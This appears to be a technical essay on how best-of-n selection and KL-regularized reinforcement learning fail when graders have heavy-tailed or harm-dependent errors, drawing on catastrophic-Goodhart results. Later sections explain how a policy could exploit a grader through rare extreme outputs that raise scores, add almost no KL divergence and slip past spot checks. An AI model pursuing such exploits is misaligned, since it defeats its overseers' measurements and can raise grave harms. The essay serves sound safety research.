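The paper describes $n^*$ as the leading-order scale at which the highest score among incorrect outputs catches up with the highest score among correct ones, not as the exact best $n$. It also bases an early-stopping rule on the formula.

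The base rate $p$ does not appear in this result because the derivation gives both groups $n$ draws, although one has $np$ and the other $n(1-p)$. The difference doesn't matter in the limit, since $\log(np)=\log n+\log p$ and the constant $\log p$ becomes negligible relative to $\log n$ as $n$ goes to infinity. At realistic sample sizes, however, $\log p$ can be the largest term in the problem.

Suppose harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful scores have mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1.5, and $p$ is 0.001. The formula gives $n^*=e^2$, or about 7. But seven draws contain a harmful output only 0.7% of the time, so there is usually no harmful score that could match the highest harmless one.

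The correction is to use each group's own count:

$$\mu_0+\sigma_0\sqrt{2\log(n(1-p))}=\mu_1+\sigma_1\sqrt{2\log(np)}.$$

Solving this numerically for the example gives a crossover at about $n=4\times10^7$. With the same two score distributions, the crossover would be at $n=15$ if half of all outputs were harmful, and at about $n=1{,}900$ if a tenth were.

The paper also gives this corrected equation, but leaves it out of the stopping rule because it made very little difference to accuracy. That finding comes from mathematics and coding problems, and gives little reassurance about harms with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 or less. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, do count a group's own draws. They approximate best-of-$n$ for scores that follow a mixture of normal distributions, using $n$ multiplied by the weight of the dominant component as the sample size.

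The exact integral can settle how well the two estimates do. Evaluating it numerically for the example gives:

| $n$ | Chance that the winner is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.054% |
| 7 | 0.057% |
| 100 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.29% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |
| $4\times10^7$ | 25% |
| $3\times10^8$ | 50% |
| $10^{10}$ | 92% |

Harmful and harmless outputs are equally likely to score highest at about 300 million draws. The uncorrected formula underestimates this number by a factor of roughly 40 million, and the corrected one by a factor of about seven. Most of the remaining error comes from the expression $\sqrt{2\log m}$, which overestimates the maximum of $m$ normal scores. Replacing it with the exact score that one draw in $m$ exceeds raises the estimate to 400 million.

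### The turn comes long before the crossover

The table suggests that the wider harmful tail can matter in practice, even though no developer will draw 300 million samples per prompt. The harm rate stops falling at four draws, passes its starting value of 0.1% at a little under 60, and reaches 0.29% by 1,000. If the harm is grave, that rise may matter far more than the point at which harmful outputs win half the time.

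The location of the turn depends on the score at which the ratio $f_1/f_0$ stops falling and starts to rise, which is 0.8 in the example. That score is higher than about 79% of outputs' scores. The effect of an extra draw depends mostly on how the harm rate changes with score near rank $n/(n+1)$, so the turn should come at about $n=3.7$. When harm is already rare, making harmful outputs ten times rarer (reducing $p$ tenfold) lowers the early part of the curve tenfold and moves the crossover to a much larger $n$, but hardly moves the turn.

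This helps to explain why the uncorrected formula's predicted $n^*$ agreed well with the observed best $n$ in the paper's simulations, for correct-answer rates between 5% and 50%. In the example too, the prediction of 7 is close to the actual turn at 4. But the agreement is partly luck. If the harmful standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the formula gives about 270,000, while the exact harm rate starts to rise after about 60 draws. A developer who trusted the formula would keep sampling long after selection had begun to raise the harm rate.

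### How fast errors disappear when the harmless tail wins

If the grader always scores harmless outputs above harmful ones, the harm rate is $p^n$, where $p$ is the chance that a single output is harmful, so it falls exponentially with $n$. If the two score distributions are normal and overlap, the harm rate falls much more slowly, even when the harmless scores have the wider tail.

Let $r=\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ be greater than 1. The highest harmless score is near $\sigma_0\sqrt{2\log n}$. The chance that one harmful score exceeds that level is roughly

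$$\exp\left(-\frac{\sigma_0^2\cdot 2\log n}{2\sigma_1^2}\right)=n^{-r^2}.$$

With a number of harmful draws proportional to $n$, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about $n\times n^{-r^2}$, so

$$H_n\approx n^{-(r^2-1)},$$

apart from a constant and factors that change more slowly than any power of $n$. This is polynomial decline: each tenfold increase in $n$ divides the harm rate by about the same number.

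The main text of *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a different exponent, $2(r-1)$, by treating both maxima as Gumbel. Appendix A.7 derives $r^2-1$ without that approximation. The two exponents are close when $r$ is near 1, but for $r=2$ they are 2 and 3, so a tenfold increase in $n$ divides the error by about 100 under the first and about 1,000 under the second. The paper's simulated accuracies followed the main-text formula well, which shows that a formula with the wrong exponent can still fit well over a limited range of $n$.

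The Gumbel exponent is wrong because the limit law describes the maximum only near its typical value. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* explains that, in general, fluctuations much larger than the typical spread follow separate "large deviation" tails. When the harmless tail is wider, a harmful output can score highest only through such a fluctuation, because the gap between the typical maxima keeps growing relative to their spreads. The Gumbel law gives the harmful maximum an exponential upper tail, but the tail of a normal distribution falls faster, so the approximation overstates the chance that a harmful output scores highest.

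The developer is worse off when both groups have the same standard deviation. Suppose it is 1 for both, and harmless outputs have a mean score one point higher. The exponent $r^2-1$ is then zero, and the harm rate falls more slowly than any power of $n$. Going from 1,000 draws to a million reduces the harm rate only about fivefold.

The harm rate can also fall polynomially when scores are not normal. If the harmless tail falls as $1/x^2$ and the harmful one as $1/x^4$, the harmless maximum is around $\sqrt n$, any one harmful output exceeds that with probability around $1/n^2$, and the harm rate falls as $1/n$. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, find a power law in a model without separate harmful and harmless classes. The outputs in this model are numerical predictions, and the judge picks the one closest to its own estimate of the answer. If that estimate is correct,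 the nearest of $k$ predictions lies at a distance of order $1/k$, so the squared error falls as $1/k^2$. If the estimate is far enough off, the error is smallest at some finite $k$ and increases with more samples. This resembles the third of the four patterns, but the cause is the judge's wrong estimate rather than a wider class of bad outputs.

### Normal maxima approach their limit very slowly

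Fisher and Tippett warned in 1928 that the maximum of $n$ normal draws approaches its limit distribution "with extreme slowness", according to *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013). Peter Hall showed in 1979 that even with the best choice of centre and spread, the largest error in the limit law's probabilities shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$, so squaring the number of draws roughly halves the error.

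Textbooks usually give simpler constants, which do slightly worse. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, show that the largest error with these is asymptotically

$$\frac{(\log\log n)^2}{16e\log n}.$$

Even this expression is too optimistic at practical sample sizes. By direct calculation, the largest error is 4.8 percentage points for $n=1{,}000$ and 3.1 points for $n=1{,}000{,}000$. An error of three points may be tolerable for judging whether the best of 1,000 answers is correct, but an approximation with that much error can't show whether a harm rate is below 0.1%.

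*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) breaks the Gumbel approximation into steps. The first treats the number of draws above a level $x$ as a Poisson variable, so the chance of no such draw is about $\exp\{-nP(X>x)\}$, with an error of order only $\log n/n$. Nearly all of the error comes from the later steps, which replace the normal tail with the Gumbel form. Someone who knows the actual tail can therefore stop after the first step, or use the exact integral, instead of relying on the limit law.

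The tail is also difficult to estimate from data because, at any finite $n$, a Weibull-type law with a slightly negative shape parameter fits the maximum of normal samples better than the Gumbel law does. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) reports that letting the shape vary with $n$ reduces the error to order $1/(\log n)^2$. The best shape is about $-0.08$ for batches of 1,000 and $-0.04$ for batches of a million, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows. Belzile and Davison likewise note that shape estimates drift slowly with batch size.

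A negative shape parameter implies a finite maximum score. For normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the approximation that suits batches of 1,000 gives a maximum of about 6.7, although normal scores have no maximum. In the worked example, harmful outputs become the majority at scores above about 6.1, which only about one output in 500 million exceeds. A tail that fits the maximum of 1,000 draws almost perfectly would therefore be badly wrong near the scores where harmful outputs become the majority.

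## How does the tail of the scoring error change the outcome?

The contest between two maxima takes the harmful and harmless score distributions as given. Explaining where those distributions come from requires a model of the grader, and the simplest is the toy model in which the score is the true value plus an error:

$$S=V+X.$$

Suppose the error $X$ has the same distribution for every output, and a harmless output is worth one point more than a harmful one. The two groups' scores then have the same shape, with neither tail wider than the other, but the harmless scores are shifted up by a point. Whether that one-point lead still matters among very high scores depends on the tail of the error.

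### Selecting above a rising threshold

Kwa and colleagues keep every output that scores at least $t$ and study how the average true value changes as $t$ rises. Best-of-$n$ is also a threshold rule, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from the outputs that score higher.

There are two theorems on this question, and both assume that the scoring error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite mean.

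Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error $X$. If $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, as it does for normal error, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs rises without limit.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires the error to be subexponential, meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Log-normal and power-law errors qualify. The theorem also requires the tail of the true value to be lighter than the tail of the error by slightly more than a factor of $t$. The average true value of the selected outputs then returns to $E[V]$, its level without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart" and find a similar divide between light-tailed and heavy-tailed error when a KL penalty limits the optimization.

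### One big error

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023), the forum post from which the paper grew, has the clearest explanation. Suppose value and error are both normal with standard deviation 1, and an output scores 10. A value of 5 with an error of 5 is then about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, because each additional point of either one lowers the probability by a larger factor than the last. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) similarly explains that when quality and noise are normal with equal spreads, a result of 4 consists on average of 2 points of each.

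Now suppose both densities fall as $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, which is a heavy tail, and an output scores 100. An even split is now about 60 times less likely than a score that comes entirely from one component. As a component grows, each extra point lowers its density by a smaller factor, so a very high score usually comes mainly from one component. If the error has the heavier tail, that component is nearly always the error.

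This does not yet explain why the average value returns to exactly its starting level. The proof of Theorem 5 divides the outputs that pass a high threshold into four groups:

- Outputs with a very low value need an error even larger than the threshold. They are too rare to matter.
- Outputs with an ordinary value pass because of one big error.
- Outputs with a sizeable value and a sizeable error are rare, because heavy tails make such combinations unlikely.
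- Outputs that pass on value alone are rare, because the value has the lighter tail.

Nearly all the selected outputs therefore have ordinary values, and within that range a higher value barely raises an output's chance of passing the threshold. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, an output with a value of 1 is only 2% more likely to score above 100 than an output with a value of 0. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, the same one-point difference makes an output 110 times as likely to score above 5.

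If the true value has a heavier tail than the scoring error, the highest scores mostly reflect high true value rather than error, and selection works very well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows this for power-law values and errors. The true value can't have the heavier tail when it is a yes-or-no label, because a label has no tail.

### Harm as a yes-or-no value

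Let harmful outputs have a true value of 0 and harmless ones a true value of 1, and let $f$ be the density of the error. To score $s$, a harmful output needs an error of $s$, while a harmless one needs only $s-1$. The odds that an output with score $s$ is harmful are therefore

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{f(s)}{f(s-1)}.$$

*Whether or Where?* classifies errors by how fast the logarithm of $f$ falls at high scores. Let $\lambda$ be the limit of $-\frac{d}{dt}\log f(t)$ as $t$ grows. The ratio $f(s)/f(s-1)$ then approaches $e^{-\lambda}$, so each case has its own limit:

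- For normal error, $\lambda$ is infinite. The last point of error becomes arbitrarily hard to get, and the harm rate goes to zero.
- For Laplace error, which has an exponential tail on both sides, $\lambda$ is one divided by the scale of the error. The harm rate levels off between zero and $p$.
- For heavy-tailed error, such as log-normal or power-law error, $\lambda$ is zero. The last point costs almost nothing, and the harm rate returns to $p$.

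With $p$ at 10%, the odds of harm start at 1 to 9. Laplace error with scale 1 multiplies them by $1/e$, which gives a limiting harm rate of 3.9%. The limit is 6.3% at scale 2 and 1.5% at scale 0.5. For normal and heavy-tailed error, the size of the error affects how quickly the harm rate approaches its limit but not the limit itself.

Evaluating the exact integral for $H_n$ shows that the three curves approach their limits differently. The tail of Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom falls as $1/x^3$.

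| $n$ | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student's $t$ error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 0.62% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.29% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| Limit | 0% | 3.9% | 10% |

At ten draws, the Laplace and Student's $t$ columns are almost the same. The Laplace curve has already reached its plateau, so more samples neither help nor hurt. But the Student's $t$ curve reaches its lowest point, about 4%, at around eight draws and then rises.

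El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found two of these patterns for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average value rose to a plateau when the error was exponential, but rose and then fell back to the unselected average when the error followed a power law.

*Whether or Where?* also proves that the harm rate never rises with rank, whatever the value of $p$, if the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. Normal and Laplace densities are log-concave. For any error density that is not, there is a yes-or-no example in which the harm rate rises with score somewhere.

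### A heavy tail can matter very late

The classification describes behaviour in the limit, which may appear only with far more samples than anyone would draw. With log-normal error, for example, the average value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations. They could not analyse this case mathematically, and they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. The later theorem shows that the average value eventually returns to its unselected level.

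But this may take an impractically large number of outputs. With the paper's log-normal error, which has a standard deviation of 0.25, the harm rate in the yes-or-no example with $p$ at 10% falls far below 1% at moderately high scores. It climbs back to 5% only at a score that fewer than 1 in $10^{85}$ outputs reach, so for any developer this heavy-tailed error is as good as a light-tailed one.

The benefit of selection disappears much faster when the error has a power-law tail. *Whether or Where?* shows that with Student's $t$ error and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the remaining benefit shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/\nu}$. When half of all outputs are harmful, the best $n$ is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five. Tripling the size of the error barely changes these numbers.

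A grader's errors may also be normally distributed for nearly all outputs and heavy-tailed for only a few, such as those with odd formatting. However rare the heavy-tailed errors are, they account for nearly all the extreme scores as $n$ grows, and the harm rate returns to $p$. But errors that affect a share $\eta$ of outputs can change $H_n$ by at most $n\eta$, as with a defect confined to the top ranks.

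### Independent error cannot raise harm above the base rate

In all three columns of the table, the harm rate stays at or below 10%, as it would for any independent error. If a harmful and a harmless output have the same error, the harmless one scores a point higher, so it passes every threshold the harmful one passes. The outputs above any threshold therefore have a harm rate of at most $p$. Since the winner is a random draw from the outputs above the runner-up's score, $H_n$ cannot exceed $p$ for any $n$. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical follow-up to the forum post, proves the threshold result for true values in general.

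"Catastrophic" is a strong word for what Theorem 5 describes, which is ending up no better than without optimization. A reader of the forum post objected that this "isn't very bad; it's where we started from!" One reply was that it is already a bad outcome if alignment methods leave a model no better than its base version. Similarly, if a developer counts on selection to reduce a 10% harm rate and the rate stays at 10%, selection has failed as a safeguard but has not made harm more likely.

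This result implies that if best-of-$n$ returns harmful outputs more often than the base model, by more than sampling noise can explain, independent error cannot be the cause. Either the grader's errors depend on whether an output is harmful, or the grader gives harmful outputs higher scores on average.

Readers of the post attacked independence more than any other assumption. One pointed out that smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Another example was a research proposal written to manipulate its judge. In both cases, the measure fails because of what the optimizer found rather than because of random noise. Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues later suggested that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under optimization, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues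 examined appeared light-tailed.

### When the grader is less reliable on harmful outputs

The simplest kind of dependence is a difference in spread. If harmful outputs are rare in a reward model's training comparisons, its scores for them are likely to be less accurate. Suppose the error is normal for both groups, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ for harmful outputs and $\sigma_0$ for harmless ones, as in the earlier case of two normal distributions. If $\sigma_1$ is larger than $\sigma_0$, the harm rate goes to 100% as more outputs are sampled, despite the harmless outputs' one-point lead and without any heavy tail in the error.

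For example, if $\sigma_0=1$, $\sigma_1=1.5$ and $p=10\%$, best-of-10 lowers the harm rate to 6.3%. The rate then rises to 12% for best-of-100, 25% for best-of-1,000 and 95% for best-of-1,000,000. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1, the rate for best-of-1,000,000 would be 0.055%.

*A normative theory of luck* describes this effect outside AI, in a 1991 model of competition between firms whose performance varies at random. With very many competitors, the top performer is probably the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average performance.

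*Whether or Where?* proves that when true values lie on a continuous scale and scoring error is normal, selection ends at the value with the largest error spread. This would be the worst value if errors grew in proportion to the true value's distance from zero and the worst value were further from zero than the best.

A developer cannot rule this out just by checking that the grader's error has an average of zero and the same variance for all outputs. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an error that averages zero at every true value, yet stronger selection makes the average true value of the selected outputs fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain the same result with an error that also has the same variance at every true value. In their example, the error has a power-law tail that gets slightly heavier as the true value gets worse, and this small difference is enough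 to cause the fall.

Suppose each output is either harmful or harmless. If the scoring error follows a Student's $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom for harmful outputs, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance for harmless ones, the selected output is almost certain to be harmful once the number of outputs $n$ is large enough.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption more systematically. They show that if value and error are jointly normal and the value has the larger variance, the average value rises in proportion to the threshold, whatever the correlation between value and error. This result does not cover the unequal spreads described above, because joint normality forces the error to have the same spread at every true value.

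The condition on the variances also matters. With a variance of 1 for the value, 4 for the error and a covariance of $-1.5$, the formula implies that raising the threshold by one point lowers the average value by about a quarter of a point. But the grader's scores would then be negatively correlated with true value even on ordinary outputs, so a developer would easily notice the problem.

The other case shows that a lighter tail can lower the average true value of the selected outputs. The true value is exponential with mean 1, and outputs with low values tend to get the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the average value falls to 0, the lowest possible value, whereas with independent heavy-tailed error it would return to 1. When the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, the average value above a threshold of 100 is about 0.01. When that probability is $1/x^2$, the average is about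 0.0001, because in this example the lighter tail concentrates large errors more heavily on the lowest-value outputs.

### Removing errors can also hurt

Unbiased, light-tailed error is not always safe if it depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with standard deviation 1. If the true value lies between $-1$ and 1, the grader adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. Otherwise the grader makes no error.

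If every output had the normal error, Theorem 6 would apply and the average value would rise without limit. In the counterexample, the scoring error no longer raises the scores of excellent outputs. About 1 output in 800 has a value between $-1$ and $1$ and still scores above 6, while only one in a billion scores that high on value alone, so nearly all the top-scoring outputs are mediocre.

Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average value as 0, the unselected average, but it is 1. For values between $-1$ and 1, the error is independent normal noise, so selection is driven towards the best value in that range. The counterexample still works because the average no longer rises without limit, but it does not show that selection does worse than random choice.

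The success described in Theorem 6 depends partly on luck, because excellent outputs reach the top by getting large positive errors as often as mediocre ones do. A grader that is more accurate on excellent outputs than on mediocre ones can therefore select worse outputs than a grader that is equally noisy on both.

### The predictions in simulation

*Whether or Where?* checks its classification in 162 simulated settings, one for each combination of nine kinds of error, six correlations between score and true value (from 0.5 to 0.95), and three distributions of the true value. Each setting uses 20,000 batches of 512 outputs, so $n$ can go up to 512.

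The main test has 54 settings in which the true value is evenly spread over a finite range with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Neither normal nor Laplace error ever produced a significant decline in true value. Student's $t$ error with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value must in theory eventually return to the average, but it was still rising at $n=512$, so a developer looking at that curve alone would see no sign of the later decline.

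A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the best $n$ was 12 at a correlation of 0.5 and 32 at a correlation of 0.95, while the loss between the peak and $n=512$ fell from 0.50 to 0.30. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with power-law error, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For $\rho=0.95$ that fraction is the top third, yet in the simulation selection kept helping up to best-of-32. The start of the decline depends on the whole error distribution, not only on its tail.

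Kwa and colleagues ran a smaller simulation that went up to $n=65{,}536$, in which the true value's standard deviation was twice that of most of the errors. With normal error, the true value kept rising as $n$ grew. With log-normal or Student's $t$ error, it usually peaked at an $n$ between about 100 and 1,000. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never noticeably raised the true value.

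All these simulations draw errors from known distributions, so they test the mathematics and show how late a decline can come, but we can't learn from them which kind of error real graders make.

*Whether or Where?* adds 12 settings with normal error whose spread depends on the true value. In six of them, the best outputs had the largest errors, and the true value was highest at $n=512$ every time. In the other six, the error's standard deviation was about seven times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. In four of these, the true value peaked (at $n=4$, 6, 12 and 32) and then declined significantly. In the worst case, best-of-512 did clearly worse than picking an output at random. The grader in the setting that peaked at $n=32$ had a rank accuracy of 83%, which would seem good enough in an ordinary evaluation.

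## What changes when the pressure comes from reinforcement learning or search?

The best-of-$n$ formulas require $n$ independent draws from a fixed base model. After reinforcement learning, even a single draw comes from a new distribution, and there is no $n$ for calculating how high that draw is likely to rank among the base model's outputs. But developers usually track how far the model has moved from the base model, as a KL divergence, so we can ask what limit that divergence puts on harm.

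### A ceiling from the KL divergence alone

Let $p$ be the base harm rate and $q$ the harm rate of the trained policy, the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model that produces the outputs. If we sort all outputs into harmful and harmless, the KL divergence of the policy from the base model splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\underbrace{q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\mathrm{kl}(q,p)}+q\,D_{\text{harmful}}+(1-q)\,D_{\text{harmless}}.$$

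The last two terms measure how much training has rearranged probabilities within each group. They can't be negative, so a policy within $K$ nats of the base model must have $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)\le K$. The largest $q$ that satisfies this is the ceiling. A policy reaches it by raising the probability of every harmful output by the same factor and lowering the probability of every harmless output by another shared factor.

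If one output in a million is harmful under the original policy, and the new policy has a KL divergence of 1 nat from it, the new harm rate $q$ can be as high as 9.5%. Best-of-$n$ reaches 1 nat at an $n$ of about 6.3. It can multiply the harm rate by at most $n$, so the rate stays below about 6 in a million.

| Base harm rate | Any policy, 1 nat | Best-of-$n$, 1 nat | Any policy, 5 nats | Best-of-$n$, 5 nats |
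|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 6.1% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.63% | 80% | 33% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.0006% | 41% | 0.04% |

The KL ceiling depends on $p$ only through its logarithm. At a divergence of 1 nat, making harmful outputs a thousand times rarer, from 0.1% to one in a million, lowers the best-of-$n$ ceiling a thousandfold but the KL ceiling only from 22% to 9.5%. When $p$ is one in a million, best-of-100 guarantees a harm rate below 1 in 10,000. To get the same guarantee from the KL ceiling, a developer would have to keep the divergence under 0.0004 nats, and training could then hardly change anything.

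The ceiling also holds for averages over prompts, because $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ is convex. It depends on the divergence of whole outputs, so 0.01 nats per token in 500-token answers counts as 5 nats.

### Training responds to the size of the scores

This upper bound is too loose to predict the harm rate, so we need to know which outputs training favours. RLHF typically maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The best policy for that objective multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{S/\beta}$, where $S$ is its score, and then rescales. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the score as a weighted sum of an output's true acceptability and a spurious feature, so the exponential amplifies both. In its two-output example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the score looked predictive in the training data.

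Under best-of-$n$ only the order of the scores matters. Here their size matters too, since an output that leads by ten points gains far more probability than one that leads by one. The odds of harm under the best policy are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{E[e^{S/\beta}\mid\text{harmful}]}{E[e^{S/\beta}\mid\text{harmless}]}.$$

In the earlier example, 0.1% of outputs are harmful, harmless scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores are normal with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1.5. The second factor is then $\exp(-1/\beta+0.625/\beta^2)$. As $\beta$ falls from infinity, the harm rate drops to 0.067% at 0.3 nats, returns to 0.1% by 1.3 nats, and reaches 50% at about 17 nats.

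Best-of-$n$ gave a curve of the same shape, but with different harm rates at the same KL divergence. At 3.1 nats, which corresponds to best-of-60, the harm rate is about 0.1% under best-of-$n$ and 0.4% under the trained policy. A developer therefore can't assume that training to a given KL divergence will produce the harm rate measured under best-of-$n$ at that divergence, even if training finds the best policy exactly.

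### How a heavy tail defeats the KL penalty

If the scores have a heavy tail, the average of $e^{S/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, and no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as one likes.

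The construction picks a high score $t$ and scales up everything beyond it until that region has total probability $c/t$. Scores there exceed $t$, so the mean rises by at least about $c$. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}.$$

With an exponential tail, $\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the required KL divergence settles near $c$ nats as $t$ grows. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required KL divergence goes to zero.

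For example, suppose the base scores follow a Student's $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and set $c=1$ and $t=1{,}000$. The base model exceeds 1,000 about once in 900 million outputs, and the new policy does so once in a thousand. Scores beyond 1,000 average 1,500, so the mean rises by about 1.5 with a divergence of about 0.013 nats from the base model. Raising $t$ to a million gives the same rise with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. For normal scores with standard deviation 1, the same rise requires at least 1.1 nats (or 0.4 nats if the normal has the same standard deviation as the Student's $t$). Kwa and colleagues illustrate a version that gives scores beyond $t$ a little more probability, $1/t^{0.8}$, so that as $t$ increases, the mean grows without limit while the divergence still approaches zero.

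By Theorem 2, if the scores have light tails, a bounded KL divergence $K$ means a bounded rise in the mean, and the rise approaches zero as the divergence does. For normal scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the rise is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. Since the score depends only on the finished text, one can reweight whole outputs by their scores and then find next-token probabilities that produce exactly those weights, without adding KL divergence. Together the theorems imply that if the true value is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, there are policies whose average score goes to infinity while their average true value ends up no better than the base model's. The theorems don't require error to be independent of true value.

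### What rare extreme outputs mean for harm

If the KL ceiling is applied to outputs that score above 1,000 instead of to harmful outputs, the policy in the example reaches it exactly. If all the policy's extreme outputs are harmful, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the harm rate, which hardly matters for a mild harm that is already common.

This matters a great deal when the harm is grave. In a billion outputs, the base model would produce about one of these extreme outputs and the trained policy would produce about a million. The developer would see a healthy rise in the average score and almost no KL divergence. A spot check of 100 outputs would miss the problem 90% of the time.

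The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Reinforcement learning typically trains on outputs from the current policy, so an output that appears once in 900 million draws is unlikely to appear unless training reaches it by smaller steps. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the average score and the divergence both grow as training continues, which could still allow the true value to rise.

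They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. If a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the grader, and how extreme those exploits are, then once the exploits score very highly, making them more extreme raises the average score more than either of the other adjustments. If this increases the divergence, the policy has to offset the increase elsewhere, and lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces the score less than exploiting the grader less often.

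The policy must also be able to produce the extreme outputs without diverging too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scores highly. A policy that copied Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and produced the highest-scoring string they found the other 1% would diverge from Llama 2-chat by about 13 nats, because Llama 2-chat almost never writes that string, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points.

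### Independent, light-tailed error only wastes divergence

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, where the score is the true value plus an independent error, both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. The average true value under the best policy then rises without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

This happens because $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\times e^{X/\beta}$, so the best policy reweights value and error separately. The true value has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on it directly with the same $\beta$. The error only adds to the KL divergence, since the policy also moves towards outputs whose errors raise their scores.

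If harmless outputs are worth one point more than harmful ones, training multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-1/\beta}$. With normal error, a best policy exists for every $\beta$ above 0, and the harm rate approaches zero as $\beta$ does. With Laplace error of scale 1, a best policy exists only for $\beta$ above 1, so the odds fall by at most a factor of $e$. A base harm rate of 10% can then fall only to 3.9%, the same plateau that best-of-$n$ reaches with this error.

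(The Laplace case also exposes a gap in the theorem as Kwa and colleagues state it. Their definition counts exponential tails as light, but with those there is no best policy at small $\beta$. The error and the value both need tails that fall faster than every exponential.)

One response is to compress the scores before training, which can turn a heavy tail into a light one but would leave best-of-$n$ unchanged. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the score prevents the catastrophic case but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits may get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one. If the developer instead applies the bounded function to the average score, rather than to each output's score, raising the average soon brings little gain, and the easiest way to keep it high is with rare, extreme outputs.

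### Penalizing large probability ratios

Another response is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ goes to 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. In between, the power $\alpha$ gives large ratios a lot of weight even when they affect few outputs. The policy from the Student's $t$ example has a KL divergence of 0.013 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 6.8 nats.

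The ceiling on harm tightens accordingly. Sorting outputs into harmful and harmless, as before, gives

$$\frac{q^2}{p}+\frac{(1-q)^2}{1-p}\le e^K$$

for order 2. With $p$ at one in a million and $K$ at 1 nat, $q$ can reach 0.13%, down from 9.5%. At infinite order it can reach only about 3 in a million. The same number of nats is a stricter limit at a higher order, so some of this protection comes from allowing the model to change less.

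With a limit on the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, the best policy multiplies base probabilities by a constant times $(S-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ for scores above a threshold $t$, and drops all outputs below it. Extreme scores have less influence because this weight grows as a power of $S-t$ rather than exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the threshold instead, but the threshold only removes low scores. At $\alpha=2$, which corresponds to the chi-squared preference optimization that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, the weight is proportional to $S-t$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the weight becomes the same for every output above the threshold, which makes the policy a quantilizer.

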